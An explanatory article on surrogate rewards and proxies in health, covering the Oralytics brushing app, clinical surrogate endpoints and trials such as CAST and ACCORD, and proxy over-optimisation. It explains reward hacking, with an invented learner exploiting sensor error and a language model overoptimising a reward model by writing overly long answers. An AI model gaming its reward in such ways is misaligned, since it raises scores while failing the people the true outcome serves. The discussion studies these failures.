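# Surrogate rewards for health outcomes: caps, penalty terms and over-optimisation

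## What is a surrogate reward, and how far is it from health?

A surrogate reward is a number that a learning system is trained to maximise in place of the quantity its designers judge it by. Designers make the two differ on purpose, because a system with little data or a simplified model of its task can score better on the quantity they care about if it trains on something slightly different. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the training reward) after each one, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards.

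In health applications, the training reward usually measures something a device can record within a day, such as steps walked or seconds of toothbrushing, rather than health itself, in the hope that health will follow. A quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one that matters is called a proxy, and a program can become very effective at raising a proxy without helping anyone much.

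### Oralytics

Oralytics is a smartphone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe its first trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors. Before the person's usual morning and evening brushing, a program decided whether to send a prompt to their phone. An earlier design paper, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, describes plans for prompts about winning a gift for oneself or for a charity, feedback on past brushing, and educational messages. Everyone took part for 70 days, so the program made 140 decisions per person.

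A program's policy is the rule it uses to turn its observations into a choice. In Oralytics, the observations are the time of day, how well the person has brushed over the past week, how many prompts they have had in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The policy uses these to set a probability of sending a prompt, and the program then randomly decides whether to send one with that probability. Every Sunday morning, the program pools all participants' records, re-estimates how much more reward results from sending a prompt than from not sending one in each situation, and adjusts the probabilities.

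A learner of this kind is a contextual bandit. It favours the action with the highest expected immediate reward in the present situation and ignores any effect tonight's prompt may have on next week's brushing. A Markov decision process is a fuller model in which actions also change later situations, so a prompt tonight can leave the person less responsive tomorrow. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, chose the bandit because brushing records are noisy and each person supplies too few of them to estimate the larger model's many parameters. They also needed an algorithm that would run reliably every day of a clinical trial.

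They believed that a prompt could only help, or at worst not affect, the brushing session right after it, so withholding a prompt would never increase the expected reward of an algorithm that counts only that session. Yet people who receive many prompts come to ignore them, which is called habituation, and annoyed users of health apps often stop using them altogether. These are delayed effects, meaning the influence of an action now on later outcomes or on the usefulness of later actions. To account for these effects, they created a surrogate reward by subtracting a penalty from the reward for sending a prompt when the person had already received many.

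A second trial, this one with a control group, is under way. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* that the program now sends a prompt with a fixed probability of one half and learns only the best time to send it. The penalised reward therefore belongs to the first trial, where it influenced whether the program sent a prompt at all.

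### From the reward to the teeth

In Oralytics, the learner maximises the training reward. The designers judge the learner by the target measure, brushing quality, which is a score in seconds that comes from the toothbrush. This score stands for how people actually brush, and brushing matters because of the true outcome, which is less dental disease. The training reward can fail to track the score, the score can fail to track actual brushing, and better brushing can fail to reduce disease, each for different reasons.

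The training reward differs from brushing quality by a penalty, which was the designers' guess at the harm prompts would do. They had brushing records from two earlier studies, of 32 and 13 people, but neither study had sent prompts, so the records held no direct evidence of how fast people tire of them. If the penalty is too large, the app stays silent on evenings when a prompt would have helped, and if it is too small, the app keeps sending prompts until people stop reading them.

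The brushing quality score can also be high when brushing is poor. It counts seconds of brushing, subtracts seconds of excessive pressure and is capped, but it doesn't measure where in the mouth the brush went. Two minutes on the front teeth can therefore earn the same score as two minutes spread over the whole mouth. The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, defines ideal brushing as two sessions a day, two minutes per session, in all four quadrants of the mouth. Trella and colleagues considered adding a measure of how evenly people covered the four zones. They left it out because it required a Bluetooth connection and a user standing close enough to the docking station, and it appeared in only about 82% of sessions in the pilot study. This was a sensible engineering decision, but it left one of the ideal's three parts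 out of the score that the learner optimises.

The sensor is another possible source of error. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain that the Oralytics team received brushing durations already processed by an outside provider and had no control over how the provider captured them. The team's software checked, for example, that the data arrived in the correct format and had no empty fields. Checks like these would not catch a duration that was wrong but plausible.

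The step from brushing to disease is the longest. Dentists have good reason to recommend fluoride toothpaste twice a day, but it is much less clear how much disease a modest rise in brushing prevents. *Behaviour change intervention for toothbrushing* (Innes, Fairhurst, Whiteside et al., 2024) reports the closest large test, the BRIGHT trial in British secondary schools. The trial randomised 4,680 pupils aged 11 to 13, by year group, to usual teaching or to a lesson plus twice-daily text messages about brushing. After six months, 86.9% of the pupils sent text messages said they brushed twice a day, against 83.0% of those given usual teaching. After two and a half years the gap had closed (81.0% and 79.9%), and 44.6% of the text-message group had at least one decayed or treated tooth, against 43.0% of the usual-teaching group. Plaque and bleeding scores did not differ significantly either.

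This result suggests that reminders can raise measured brushing for some months and leave the teeth much as they would have been. It doesn't show that brushing fails to protect teeth, since by the end the two groups were brushing about equally often. The increase itself is also uncertain because, as Ramasubbu and Lewney (2024) point out in *Can a behaviour change toothbrushing intervention prevent dental caries in 11–13-year-olds?*, the pupils reported their own brushing and no sensor verified it. Some pupils may only have said they brushed more, or they may have brushed more but too little or too briefly to prevent disease. The trial cannot separate these explanations. Oralytics has a better way to measure brushing, but its first trial followed each person for only 70 days, whereas the pupils' gain was still visible at six months.

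### Two uses of the word "surrogate"

The vocabulary of this work is likely to confuse readers from medicine. Trella and colleagues call brushing quality the "true target" and use "surrogate" for the penalised reward. In clinical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the true outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. By that usage, brushing quality is already a surrogate, and the Oralytics reward is a surrogate for a surrogate. The later paper on the deployed algorithm more carefully calls brushing the "proximal health outcome", with "proximal" meaning near.

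The two fields disagree about more than terminology, because they use surrogates for different reasons. Trialists measure blood pressure because strokes take too long to count, but they would use strokes if they could. The Oralytics designers could measure brushing quality after every session and could have trained on it directly. They chose a different reward because they expected it to lead a short-sighted learner to achieve more brushing overall. The idea came from control engineering. They cited work by Jain and colleagues (2021) in which a controller with an approximate model of its surroundings could achieve a lower true cost by minimising a different cost function.

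A surrogate reward and a surrogate endpoint therefore need different tests. The surrogate reward succeeds if training on it raises total brushing quality more than training on brushing quality itself does, which a simulation or a ten-week trial can examine. A surrogate endpoint succeeds if improving it improves health. Adjusting the penalty has no effect on whether better brushing quality improves health, and an app could pass the first test while its users kept getting cavities.

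### Why nobody trains on tooth decay

The first obstacle to rewarding the learner directly for preventing disease is that tooth decay can be measured only a few times per person at most, years apart. Oralytics revises its policy every week and needs a reward for each recent decision. The protocol for the school trial, *Brushing RemInder 4 Good oral HealTh (BRIGHT) trial*, specified a three-year follow-up with decay as the primary outcome. On that schedule, a participant would have left Oralytics more than two and a half years before the reward arrived, and the reward would still not show which of the 140 decisions were responsible for it.

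New decay is also rare over a short period. Few of the 79 participants would be likely to develop a cavity within 70 days, so almost every decision would receive the same reward. A learning algorithm cannot improve when good and bad decisions are rewarded equally.

Tooth decay has many causes besides irregular brushing. *Acceptability of the Brushing RemInder 4 Good oral HealTh (BRIGHT) trial intervention*, a study of how pupils and school staff received the programme, also links the higher risk of decay in adolescence to sugary drinks and insufficient fluoride. An app that sends brushing prompts can do little about those two. The main BRIGHT result suggests how much other causes can obscure an effect. Among the 2,383 pupils examined at both the start and the end, the odds ratio for decay in the text-message group compared with the others was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.26), which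 fits a modest benefit about as well as a modest harm. If a trial of that size cannot settle whether a whole programme helps, an app will not learn from 79 people's cavities whether to send a prompt on a given evening.

Even the new Oralytics trial uses a measure of brushing as its primary outcome. Veeva's registry listing, *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, defines it as the change in how closely participants keep to the recommended frequency and duration of brushing over 19 weeks.

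### Goodhart's law, and errors a learner can exploit

Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Among people who brush for the usual reasons, long brushing sessions go with clean teeth. Once a program starts choosing actions because they lengthen sessions, some of the added seconds may come about for other reasons, and those seconds may not clean teeth as well. The program also influences the data it learns from. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which past data determine the prompts, and the prompts influence behaviour and so the data the algorithm collects next.

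Some flaws in a measure do little or no harm. Suppose a person brushes for 100 seconds after a prompt and 90 seconds without one, but the sensor always records five seconds too few, giving 95 and 85. Oralytics acts on the difference between sending and not sending a prompt, which is still ten seconds, so it learns the same policy. Random errors slow learning but favour neither action on average.

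The first trial had a fault that, much like noise, wasted information but gave the learning algorithm nothing to exploit. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6% of the half-day windows with both a prompt and a brushing session, the brushing came first. (They write that prompts went out at the brushing times participants had given at enrolment; according to both earlier papers on the algorithm, they went out an hour before those times.) A prompt that arrives after brushing cannot have changed that session, so prompts would have looked less effective than well-timed ones are.

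A learner can exploit an error in its reward when the size of the error depends on the learner's actions. Suppose, as an invented example, that prompts about winning gifts led some people to leave the brush running on the edge of the sink. The brush might record 120 seconds after a prompt and 90 without one, even though they brushed for 90 seconds either way. The learner would then raise the probability of sending prompts in the situations where this happened most, and each weekly update would raise it further. This requires no intention to cheat, because the learner favours whichever action is followed by the larger recorded number. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that fails to improve the true outcome or makes it worse. Over-optimisation is the broader problem of optimising a proxy past the point where the true outcome stops improving, and it can happen even with a proxy that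 worked well at first.

An exploitable error can do more damage when the learner has more actions to choose from. The Oralytics program can only send a prompt or not send one, so it has few ways to go badly wrong, while a system that writes free text has vastly more. KL divergence is a common measure of how far a trained policy has moved from its starting policy. It is zero if the app still sends prompts with the same probabilities as on its first day, and it grows as those probabilities move further from where they started.

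Designers can also alter the reward itself. A cap limits how much of the measured quantity earns reward, so that a learner gains nothing from pushing people to brush for ten minutes. A penalty term is an amount subtracted from the reward when an action is expected to do harm, such as sending another prompt to somebody who has already had too many. Oralytics uses both, but its designers judge results by brushing quality, which includes the cap and not the penalty.

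## When does improving a measured quantity improve health?

A treatment that improves a measurement will improve health if it affects health only through what is measured. Brushing prompts, for example, protect teeth if they lead people to brush better and don't affect teeth in any other way. This condition has failed in several large trials, including trials of drugs that doctors had good reason to think would save lives. Since the 1980s, statisticians have tried to work out which measurements can stand in for the true outcome and how to tell.

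### Prentice's criteria

Researchers in the 1980s often accepted a measurement as a surrogate endpoint if it was easy to take and correlated well with the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measurement is a surrogate if a valid test of the null hypothesis that treatments have the same effect on the measurement is also a valid test of the null hypothesis that they have the same effect on the true outcome.

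He then turned the definition into conditions that researchers could check against data. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives and S the history of the patient's measurements up to time t. Let λ(t) be the hazard, which is the rate at which patients who have so far escaped the event (death, say) suffer it at time t. In slightly simplified notation, the conditions are:

1. λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). Patients with the same measurement history face the same risk whichever treatment they had.
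2. λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t). The measurement history predicts the risk.
3. E[λ(t | S) | Z] ≠ E[λ(t | S)]. When treatments differ in their effect on the measurement, the difference changes the average risk. This excludes the odd case in which a treatment shifts the measurement in ways that cancel out exactly.

The equality in the first condition is hard to satisfy. If doctors use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival, the treatments they compare must affect survival only through their effect on the tumour. A drug with life-threatening side effects fails this requirement. Prentice also considered breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" then has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis run almost no risk of dying of the disease, and narrow enough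 that women with the diagnosis run the same risk whether or not they were screened.

No measurement is therefore a valid surrogate for every comparison. Prentice noted that blood pressure may be valid for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, brushing scores might be valid for comparing two kinds of reminder, but they would be useless for comparing a reminder to fluoride varnish, which protects teeth without changing how people brush.

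Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, uses a common four-part version. The treatment must significantly improve both the measurement and the outcome, the two must correlate, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the measurement. Meeting the last condition is weak evidence, because an effect can lose significance simply because the trial was small. The criteria also require a trial that measured the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. Molenberghs and his co-authors (2002) add that the criteria match Prentice's definition of a surrogate only when the endpoints are binary. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*,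 a reporting standard from 2024, calls the criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice".

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a measurement that predicts a health outcome and still make the outcome worse, so correlation between the two does not show that improving the measurement will improve health. This is called the surrogate paradox. To see how it arises, suppose 1,000 patients take a drug, 1,000 similar patients do not, and a blood test gives each patient a good or a poor reading.

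| | Good reading | Deaths | Poor reading | Deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 | 60 (10%) | 80 |
| Drug | 700 | 70 (10%) | 300 | 45 (15%) | 115 |

The drug raises the number of good readings from 400 to 700. In both groups, patients with good readings die less often than patients with poor ones. Yet the drug causes 35 extra deaths, because a side effect adds five percentage points to everyone's risk. A researcher with only the records of untreated patients would apply those patients' death rates to the new mix of readings, expect 65 deaths (5% of 700 plus 10% of 300), and conclude that the drug saves 15 lives. The better readings may save those 15 lives, but the side effect kills 50 people. The example violates Prentice's first condition, since a patient with a good reading has a 5% risk without the drug and a 10% risk with it.

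The paradox can also arise without a side effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* stresses that a measurement and an outcome may share causes that the statistical model leaves out. For example, careful people may brush longer and also eat less sugar. Long brushing would then predict healthy teeth even if the extra brushing did very little, and an app that got people to brush longer would not change how much sugar they ate.

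An average can also mislead when an intervention affects people differently. Suppose prompts lead people who already brush well to brush for longer, but annoy people whose teeth are decaying, who then brush less. If the first group is larger, average brushing time can rise while decay gets worse.

### Three trials in which the measure improved and patients did worse

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats arising in the lower chambers of the heart. Heart attack survivors who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave each of 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to see whether the extra beats subsided. The beats subsided in 1,727 patients (75%), and only those patients were randomly assigned to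 the drug or a placebo.

The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). About two-thirds of the deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

Every patient in the comparison had already responded to the drugs in the trial's first phase, so a failure to reduce extra beats could not explain the result. The drugs must have harmed patients in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture. One candidate is a bad interaction with poor blood supply to the heart muscle. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites evidence that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after "non-Q-wave" heart attacks, which usually damage only part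 of the thickness of the heart wall, and by 1.7 after the other type. Because this is a comparison of subgroups, it suggests a mechanism but does not establish one. CAST also does not show whether extra beats cause any deaths or are only a sign of a damaged heart, and it does not show that the drugs are harmful for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have stretched a finding about heart attack survivors to heart conditions that the trial did not cover.

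ACCORD, a trial in type 2 diabetes, tested whether lowering blood sugar close to normal would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It used HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The 10,251 patients had a median HbA1c of 8.1%, and about a third already had cardiovascular disease. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in the intensive-treatment group and 7.0 to 7.9% in the standard-treatment group. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that the groups reached 6.4% and 7.5%. The investigators ended this part of the trial early, after about three and a half years, when 257 patients had died under intensive treatment and 203 under standard treatment, according to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*. The risk of death was 22% higher with intensive treatment (P = 0.04).

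The cause of the harm is less clear than in CAST. Intensive treatment caused far more severe episodes of low blood sugar, in 16.2% of patients against 5.1%. It also meant more drugs per patient, any of which might have been harmful. ADVANCE, a similar trial with 11,140 patients, brought its intensive group to the same blood test reading, 6.4%, but only 2.7% of that group had severe low blood sugar, and deaths fell by a statistically insignificant 7%. The same reading therefore went with different results, depending on the patients and on how their doctors lowered their blood sugar. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* relates the trials' conflicting results partly to how long patients had been ill, since an older British trial in newly diagnosed patients found fewer heart attacks and strokes in the long run.

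Even the direction of ACCORD's effect is in some dispute. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* adjusts the trial's data for patients' changes of treatment and finds a benefit. This adjustment depends on assumptions about why patients changed treatment, which gives up part of the protection of random assignment, so I would put more weight on the original comparison. HbA1c is a better surrogate for other outcomes. In the same trials that failed to show a cardiovascular benefit, intensive treatment reduced the type of damage to small blood vessels that harms the eyes and kidneys.

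In the CHOIR trial, the measured quantity was haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with chronic kidney disease often have too little of it, and those with low levels have more heart disease. *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that 1,432 patients in the trial received epoetin alfa, a drug that increases red blood cell production. Doctors aimed for 13.5 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre in 715 patients and 11.3 in the other 717, and doctors and patients knew which target applied. The main outcome was the first of death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for heart failure. After a median of 16 months, the rate of these events was 34% higher in the high-target group (95% confidence interval 3% to 74%), according to *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis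 patients 2005–13*.

The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, and the groups were not perfectly matched. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* notes that the high-target group began with more past hypertension, more past bypass surgery and worse heart failure, which led some researchers to doubt the finding. Later evidence still makes a benefit look unlikely. In TREAT, a trial of 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease, aiming for about 13 grams with a related drug made little difference to the combined rate of death and cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.05) and nearly doubled the rate of stroke (1.92).

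These trials cannot separate the effect of higher haemoglobin from the effect of a higher drug dose, because patients took more of the drug to reach the higher target. The British *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* reflects this uncertainty by suggesting that its haemoglobin targets apply only to patients on this class of drug, not to those who take iron alone.

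### More brushing reported, as many cavities

Brushing messages are much less likely than heart drugs to do direct harm, but they may improve the measured quantity without improving the teeth. Borrelli, Endrighi and colleagues (2025), in *Parent-Targeted Oral Health Text Messaging for Underserved Children Attending Pediatric Clinics*, tested text messages for parents of children under seven at four clinics in Boston. They randomly assigned 754 parent-child pairs to receive messages about the child's teeth or equally frequent messages about reading, safety and other child health topics. The messages ran for four months, then for another month a year after the start.

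At four months, parents in the dental group reported that their child's teeth were brushed 12.9 times a week, against 11.3 in the comparison group. At two years, the figures were 12.0 and 11.1. At that point, 65.1% of the dental group reported brushing twice every day, against 54.4% of the comparison group. Parents in the dental group also reported more use of fluoride toothpaste and more dental check-ups. Over the two years, an estimated 43.0% of children in the dental group and 42.7% in the comparison group developed a new cavity in their baby teeth (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.56).

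This tests the link from brushing to decay more directly than the British school trial, where the two groups were brushing about equally often by the end. Here the reported difference in brushing lasted the full two years. But the parents' reports may be wrong. The dental messages set a goal of brushing twice a day and awarded electronic badges for progress towards it, so parents who received them knew which answer was desirable. Borrelli and colleagues defend their method, in which parents recalled the previous week day by day, as validated and having little recall bias, but this defence addresses poor memory better than it addresses parents' wish to please.

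If the reports are accurate, the gain may still have been too small to matter. One more brushing a week, on top of eleven, is a modest change, and the children's sugar intake did not differ between the groups. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in the share of children with new cavities from 23.9% to 14.3%, which is a lot to expect from such a small change. Largely because of the pandemic, only 41.9% of the children had the final dental examination. The families who missed it were poorer on average, and the main result relies on statistical estimates for the missing children. With the sample it achieved, the trial had a 58% chance of detecting the planned effect. The researchers also suggest that two years may be too short for better habits to show up as fewer cavities.

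### Testing a surrogate across many trials

Researchers need many trials to find out whether a treatment's effect on a measure predicts its effect on the outcome, because each trial gives only one pair of effects. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe the resulting approach. For each trial i, analysts estimate the effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and the effect on the true outcome, βᵢ, then test how well α predicts β across the trials. The usual summary is the trial-level R², the share of the variation in β that α accounts for. R² is 1 if β rises in strict proportion to α, and 0 if knowing α doesn't help predict β.

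There is also an individual-level R², which describes how well the measure predicts the outcome among patients, and the two R² values can differ. Extra heartbeats predicted death in individual heart attack survivors, which is why CAST took place, but a drug's success in suppressing them was a poor guide to its effect on survival. For this reason, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on the treatments the health service should pay for, has told companies that an association among patients is not enough by itself.

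Analysts can also work out a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the measure that would let them conclude that the outcome improves too. A drug that improves the measure by less than this would still need a trial of the outcome itself. Nobody has settled how high R² should be, though Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has proposed cut-offs. A relationship found in older drugs may not hold for one that works differently, so Prentice's point about the treatments under comparison applies to this test too.

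For brushing messages, the school trial and the Boston trial would give such an analysis two points, each near zero on both axes. A line through them would be almost no help in predicting the effect of a large and lasting improvement in brushing.

### What surrogates offer

The main argument for surrogates is that they allow smaller and shorter trials. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. To detect a shift of half a standard deviation in a measure such as blood pressure, it needs about 63 in each group and may take only weeks. Prentice adds that events soon after treatment can be easier to interpret than a death years later, by which time patients have had other treatments and illnesses.

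Improving some surrogates has improved health. Drugs that lower blood pressure through different mechanisms have prevented strokes in many trials, and HIV drugs that reduce the amount of virus in the blood keep patients alive. Both measures are close to the cause of the harm. High blood pressure itself damages blood vessels and HIV itself destroys immune cells, whereas the extra heartbeats in CAST may have been only a sign of existing damage. Improving a measure this close to the cause is more likely to do some good, though the treatment can still have side effects.

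Regulators try to use surrogates to approve drugs faster without relying on them permanently. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had an accelerated route for serious conditions that lack good treatments. A company can win approval on a surrogate thought to predict benefit, but must then run trials that measure the benefit directly, and the agency may withdraw the drug if those trials fail to show it. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of such conditional decisions in both licensing and payment.

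### The surrogate index

Where no single measure is good enough, several together may be. Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, a prediction of a long-term outcome from a set of short-term measures. An analyst needs two sets of data. One is a collection of older records that contain the short-term measures S, background characteristics X and the long-term outcome Y. The other is a new experiment that contains S and X but has not run long enough to observe Y. The analyst uses the older records to estimate

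μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the average long-term outcome for people with given measures and characteristics. This function is the index. The analyst then computes it for everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages, so that in a simple randomised trial

estimated long-term effect = average μ among the treated − average μ among the untreated.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the estimate. Treatment in the experiment must be unrelated to other causes of the outcome, which random assignment ensures. Among people with the same S and X, treatment must be unrelated to Y, which is Prentice's first condition applied to a set of measures. And people with the same S and X must have the same distribution of outcomes in the old records as in the new experiment, an assumption called comparability.

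Adding measures makes the second of these assumptions more plausible, because the recorded data then capture more of the ways the treatment affects the outcome. It doesn't remove hidden common causes of the measures and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that these can make the index overestimate long-term effects, even when the treatment works entirely through the short-term measures. If careful people brush longer and eat less sugar, and the old records don't include sugar intake, the index will count protection from diet as an effect of brushing. It will then overestimate the benefit of an app that only increases brushing time.

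The index can work well where these problems are mild. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its estimates with those based on the revenue customers had actually brought in after 18 months, and found the two indistinguishable from the first month on. But choosing which customers to target on the basis of one to six months' revenue did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. Short-term revenue was therefore a poor thing to optimise, even though it was the same quantity measured sooner.

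*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how technology companies judge their experiments, finds that practitioners also use "surrogate index" more loosely, for any formula that turns short-run effects into a long-run estimate. The simplest is an "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. For Oralytics, this would mean assuming that ten extra seconds of brushing during the 70 days lead to ten extra seconds years later. The effect in the school trial faded, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

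A proper index for tooth decay might combine brushing time, pressure, coverage of the mouth, plaque and diet, and be fitted to records of people whose dentists later counted their cavities. It would probably predict decay better than the brushing score. But those records would come from people who had received no prompts from a program. Comparability would therefore be least secure for the prompts that a learner trained on the index came to favour.

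## Why can optimising an imperfect proxy harder make the true outcome worse?

Optimising an imperfect proxy harder makes the true outcome worse once raising the proxy further harms health more than it helps. This can happen because the highest scores come mostly from measurement error, because the measured quantity stops being good for people beyond some level, or because the learner takes time, money or attention away from something its reward leaves out. Better measurement helps only with the first problem, so even a perfectly accurate sensor would not make a proxy safe to maximise.

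### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose the designers of a brushing app write 1,000 versions of a prompt and try each on a few people. The versions' true effects on brushing time are normally distributed (a bell curve) around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Each measured effect includes an error that has the same distribution and doesn't depend on the true effect. The designers adopt the version with the highest measured effect.

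Let V be the true effect, X the error and U = V + X the measured effect. When V and X are normal with mean zero,

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The two variances are equal here, so the expected true effect is half the measured one. The highest of the 1,000 measured effects is about 46 seconds on average, so the winning prompt truly adds about 23. Designers who expected 46 will be disappointed, but they have still done much better than by picking a prompt at random, which would add nothing on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in general, this kind of noise by itself makes the true outcome rise more slowly than the score but cannot make the true outcome fall.

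The result depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually needs a good prompt as well as a lucky error. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme errors much more often, as with a sensor that is usually a few seconds out but occasionally records an hour of brushing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors have sufficiently heavy tails, true values have lighter ones, and the two are independent, the expected true value of the options that reach a required score falls back to the average of all options as that score rises. This happens because a very high score becomes far more likely to come from one enormous error than from an excellent prompt.

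The table shows how much the winning prompt really adds on average under each kind of error. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled by 10 seconds.

| Prompts tried | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 23 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 34 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

With heavy-tailed errors, designers who try ten prompts do better than designers who try a million, though even the second group does no worse than if it picked at random. A blog post on the same result, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, stresses that errors independent of the true value can cancel the whole benefit of selection but don't lower the true value indefinitely.

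Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are also independent of the true values, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. Suppose the trial measures very good and very bad prompts exactly, but measures middling ones (true effects between −10 and 10 seconds) with an error whose standard deviation is 20 seconds. Once the designers have tried many prompts, the top scorer is almost always a middling one that adds at most 10 seconds, and trying more prompts doesn't change this.

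Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. They used the models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't establish it, because the researchers could see only the scores, not the error in each one.

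### More of a good thing

A proxy can also fail when the measurement is exact, if the measured quantity does good only up to a point. Suppose that x seconds of brushing bring a health benefit of

h(x) = x − x²/300.

This curve is invented, and its units are arbitrary.

| Seconds of brushing | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 48 | 63 | 72 | 75 | 72 | 48 | 0 |

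After x seconds, each extra second adds 1 − x/150 to the benefit, so the benefit peaks at 150 seconds and returns to zero at 300. A learner rewarded for each second gets as much for the 200th as for the 20th, so nothing in the reward stops it from going past the peak.

The designers would not see the problem in records of ordinary brushing. If people's brushing times were spread evenly between 60 and 120 seconds, the correlation between time and benefit would be 0.99. A straight line through the two ends of that range predicts a benefit of 144 at 300 seconds, but the true benefit there is zero. The designers would have good evidence for their proxy within the range they observed, but the learner would move people outside it.

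A rising average can also hide harm, even when that average is below the curve's peak. If an app gets one person to brush for 230 seconds instead of 180, but annoys another into brushing for 30 seconds instead of 60, their average time rises from 120 to 130 seconds while their average benefit falls from 60 to about 40.

Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem with written answers. If longer answers are always better in the examples a reward model learns from, it may score longer answers higher without limit. A language model trained on those scores will then write answers so long that the extra words no longer help. The relation between proxy and outcome may also bend in the ACCORD and CHOIR medical trials, although neither trial can rule out that the drugs themselves did the harm.

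A real benefit curve might flatten out instead of falling. Extra brushing would then not hurt people, and its main drawback would be taking time they could have spent on something else.

### What the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a learner whose reward covers only some of the things people value. The world has L attributes, such as health, leisure and money, and people's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. Every attribute uses some resources, and a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, restricts which combinations of attributes are possible. The learner maximises a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L).

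Their example is a website that recommends content. Its overall utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and the learner raises the first two equally by lowering the others.

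| Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07 | 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the learner raises overall utility, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. Once each passes 5 units, further increases lose more utility than they add. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers overall utility by almost 2. A learner that stopped slightly short of the proxy's maximum would have avoided much of this loss.

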